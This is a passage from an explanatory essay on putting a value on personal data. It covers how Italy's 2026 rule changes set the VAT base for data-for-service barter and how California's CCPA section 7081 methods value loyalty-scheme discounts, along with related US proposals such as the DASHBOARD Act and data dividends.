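While the platforms were contesting these claims, Italy twice changed the tax base for all barter, as DLA Piper's *Barter transactions* (2026) describes. From 1 January 2026, the 2026 budget law based the tax on cost instead of normal value. Businesses complained that they didn't always know which costs to count and didn't want to reveal them to trading partners. A law in force since 23 May therefore bases the tax on the value the two sides agree in their contract, as long as it is no lower than cost.

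Suppose the web designer would normally charge €3,000 for the hotel's site, it costs her €1,200 to make, and the contract values it at €2,000:

| Rule | Tax base for the website | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value (before 2026) | €3,000 | €660 |
| Cost (January 2026) | €1,200 | €264 |
| Agreed value, but at least cost (May 2026) | €2,000 | €440 |
| The May rule, if the contract says €500 | €1,200 | €264 |

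The May rule applies to barter under contracts signed or renewed on or after 1 January 2026. Businesses that used either normal value or cost between 1 January and 23 May are protected. Assonime, an association of Italian companies, wants the minimum to include only costs on which the business paid VAT, which would leave out wages. The tax authorities have not yet said whether they agree.

Meta's 2015 to 2021 accounts fall under the old rule, so their base doesn't change. For newer accounts, the May rule would probably set the base at cost again, if a court accepted that they are barter at all, because a free platform's terms of use don't put a price on the service and the minimum would be the only figure available. The treatment of someone who joined in 2012 is less clear, and may depend on whether clicking "accept" on updated terms counts as renewing the contract.

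In December 2025, Senator Mario Turco of the Five Star Movement proposed a more direct solution. His bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni in materia di applicazione dell'imposta sul valore aggiunto alle prestazioni digitali* (2025), would make digital services subject to VAT when users pay with data, with normal value as the tax base. Its introduction says that the current claims lack a clear and explicit basis in legislation, an admission that helps Meta's defence. The bill covers only suppliers established in Italy, so it would not apply to the best-known target, the Dublin-based Meta company facing the claim, unless that company counts as having an Italian establishment.

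The companies appealed against the claims in 2025. Italian tax cases can pass through three levels of courts, and a court at any level could ask the Court of Justice for a ruling. No court appears to have decided the VAT cases by early December 2026.

### Discounts for data in California

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, people can tell a business to delete their data or stop selling it, and the business may not punish them for doing so. It may still charge them more, or give a discount to everyone else, if the difference is reasonably related to the value that the data provides to the business. (The original 2018 text referred to the value provided "to the consumer", which made little sense, and legislators corrected it the following year.)

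The rule is meant to stop companies from making privacy a luxury. For the kettle shop whose purchase records are worth $3 each, it should keep the discount for data near $3. The regulations give the example of a music service that is free but charges $5 a month to people who opt out of the sale of their data. The service has to show that $5 a month is reasonably related to what the data is worth to it. A business that can't make a good-faith estimate of that value may not offer the deal.

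The business must also publish its estimate and describe how it reached it. Section 7081 of the regulations requires a reasonable method, used in good faith, that considers at least one of these:

| | What the business may consider |
|---|---|
| 1 | The marginal value of selling, collecting or deleting one consumer's data |
| 2 | The average value of doing so |
| 3 | The total value of consumers' data, divided by the number of consumers |
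| 4 | Revenue from selling, collecting or keeping the data |
| 5 | Expenses of selling, collecting or keeping it |
| 6 | Expenses of offering the discount or other incentive |
| 7 | Profit from selling, collecting or keeping the data |
| 8 | Any other practical and reasonably reliable method, used in good faith |

The business may base its estimate on data from people across the United States, not only Californians. The regulations don't rank the methods or specify how close a discount must be to the estimate.

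### One loyalty card, three answers

Suppose a supermarket chain has 500,000 loyalty card members, who each save an average of $40 a year. These discounts cost the chain $20 million a year, and running the scheme costs another $1 million. The chain uses the members' purchase records to plan its stock and to sell advertising to food companies, which together bring in an extra $10 million a year. If one member asked the chain to delete her records, it would lose about 30 cents.

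| Method in section 7081 | Calculation | Value of one member's data |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal value (1) | Loss if one member's records go | $0.30 |
| Total value per consumer (3) | $10 million ÷ 500,000 | $20 |
| Expenses of the incentive (6) | $21 million ÷ 500,000 | $42 |

The highest estimate, $42, is 140 times the lowest, 30 cents. If the data is worth 30 cents, a $40 discount looks like a heavy penalty on people who want privacy. If it is worth $42, the discount is slightly less than fair payment. If it is worth $20, the chain is offering twice the data's value, and nobody can be sure whether the discount is "reasonably related" to that value.

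The third calculation is close to circular, because a chain that values data by what it spends on the discount can justify a discount of any size. If the chain doubled the discount to $80, its expenses would rise to $82 per member, and the discount would still pass. The only limit is that the method has to be reasonable and in good faith.

What a company spends on something is some evidence of its value, as the Court of Justice assumed in *Empire Stores*. A chain wouldn't normally pay $42 for something worth $20. But this chain is also paying for loyalty, because members who collect discounts are less likely to shop elsewhere. Retailers objected while the state was writing the regulations that loyalty schemes reward repeat business, and that the law required them to explain the discount by the value of data, which wasn't mainly what they were paying for.

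A platform saves tax in Italy if one user's data is worth nothing, but a company that wants to charge for privacy in California needs the data to be worth a lot. The same platform could reasonably argue in Italy that a single user's data has no value, and in California that it should be valued at the average for all its users.

### Missing notices

California's enforcement has started with the notices companies must give customers. On 28 January 2022, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that his office had written to major companies in retail, home improvement, travel and food services, alleging that they hadn't given customers the required notice of their loyalty schemes' terms. The companies had 30 days to comply with the law. In an earlier case, a grocery chain added a notice to its privacy policy after the office contacted it. Neither action challenged a company's estimate of what its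 customers' data was worth.

Customers would find it difficult to challenge these estimates because they see only the estimate and a short description of the method, not the sales figures behind it. Some notices give no useful dollar figure and state only that the data is worth about as much as the benefits members receive, which repeats the legal test without showing that the scheme passes it.

Privacy groups object to the exception itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long opposed "pay-for-privacy" schemes because people with little money are the least able to refuse a discount. A more accurate estimate wouldn't resolve this objection. Even if the supermarket's data were worth $40 per member, a poor family would still find it harder than a rich one to give up the $40.

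A stricter version of section 7081 could at least require every business to use the same method. Total value per consumer would be a sensible choice for a scheme open to everybody, because the chain sets terms for all its customers at once rather than bargaining with the last one to join. This method would also rule out the circular calculation. The chain would still have to estimate what it would earn without the data, which is easy for a company that runs experiments like Alibaba's but expensive for a small shop.

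### Telling users what they are worth, or paying them

In June 2019, US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the DASHBOARD Act, a federal bill that would have made services with more than 100 million monthly US users disclose such figures. Every 90 days, the services would have had to tell each user what data they collected and roughly what it was worth. They would also have had to report the total value of their users' data to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, which would have developed methods for calculating it. Congress didn't pass the bill.

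The Commission would have faced the same choice as California. If the shopping app were large enough for the law to apply, it could have valued Ana's history at either 2.5 cents or $1 in its quarterly message to her. She might conclude from the lower figure that her privacy hardly matters. The total in the annual report would have been more informative because it doesn't depend on how the value is divided among users, and regulators and investors could have compared it from year to year.

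A data dividend, such as the one Governor Newsom proposed in the same year, can also be calculated from a total alone if everyone gets an equal share. In 2020, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang launched the Data Dividend Project, which tried to sign people up to jointly exercise their rights under California's privacy law and demand payment. Like a data union's threat to strike, this strategy was sound in principle but would require a very large membership, because a company like the shopping app would lose little if a tenth of its users left.

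The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes these dividends as well. It argues that the payments would be small and would encourage people to see privacy as something to sell, and that the law should instead limit what companies collect. A dividend paid to everybody, including people who refused to share data, would not encourage people to sell their privacy, but it would be an ordinary tax-funded benefit.

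In *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) want a market to replace both free access for platforms and rules so strict that they amount to a ban. They argue that sharing data can create a lot of value but that "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, now capture almost all of it. Cash sales would give tax offices and regulators a price to look up. That price would still be a poor guide to what the data contributes, because people like Ana and Ben would push down the price of each other's data in a legal market too.
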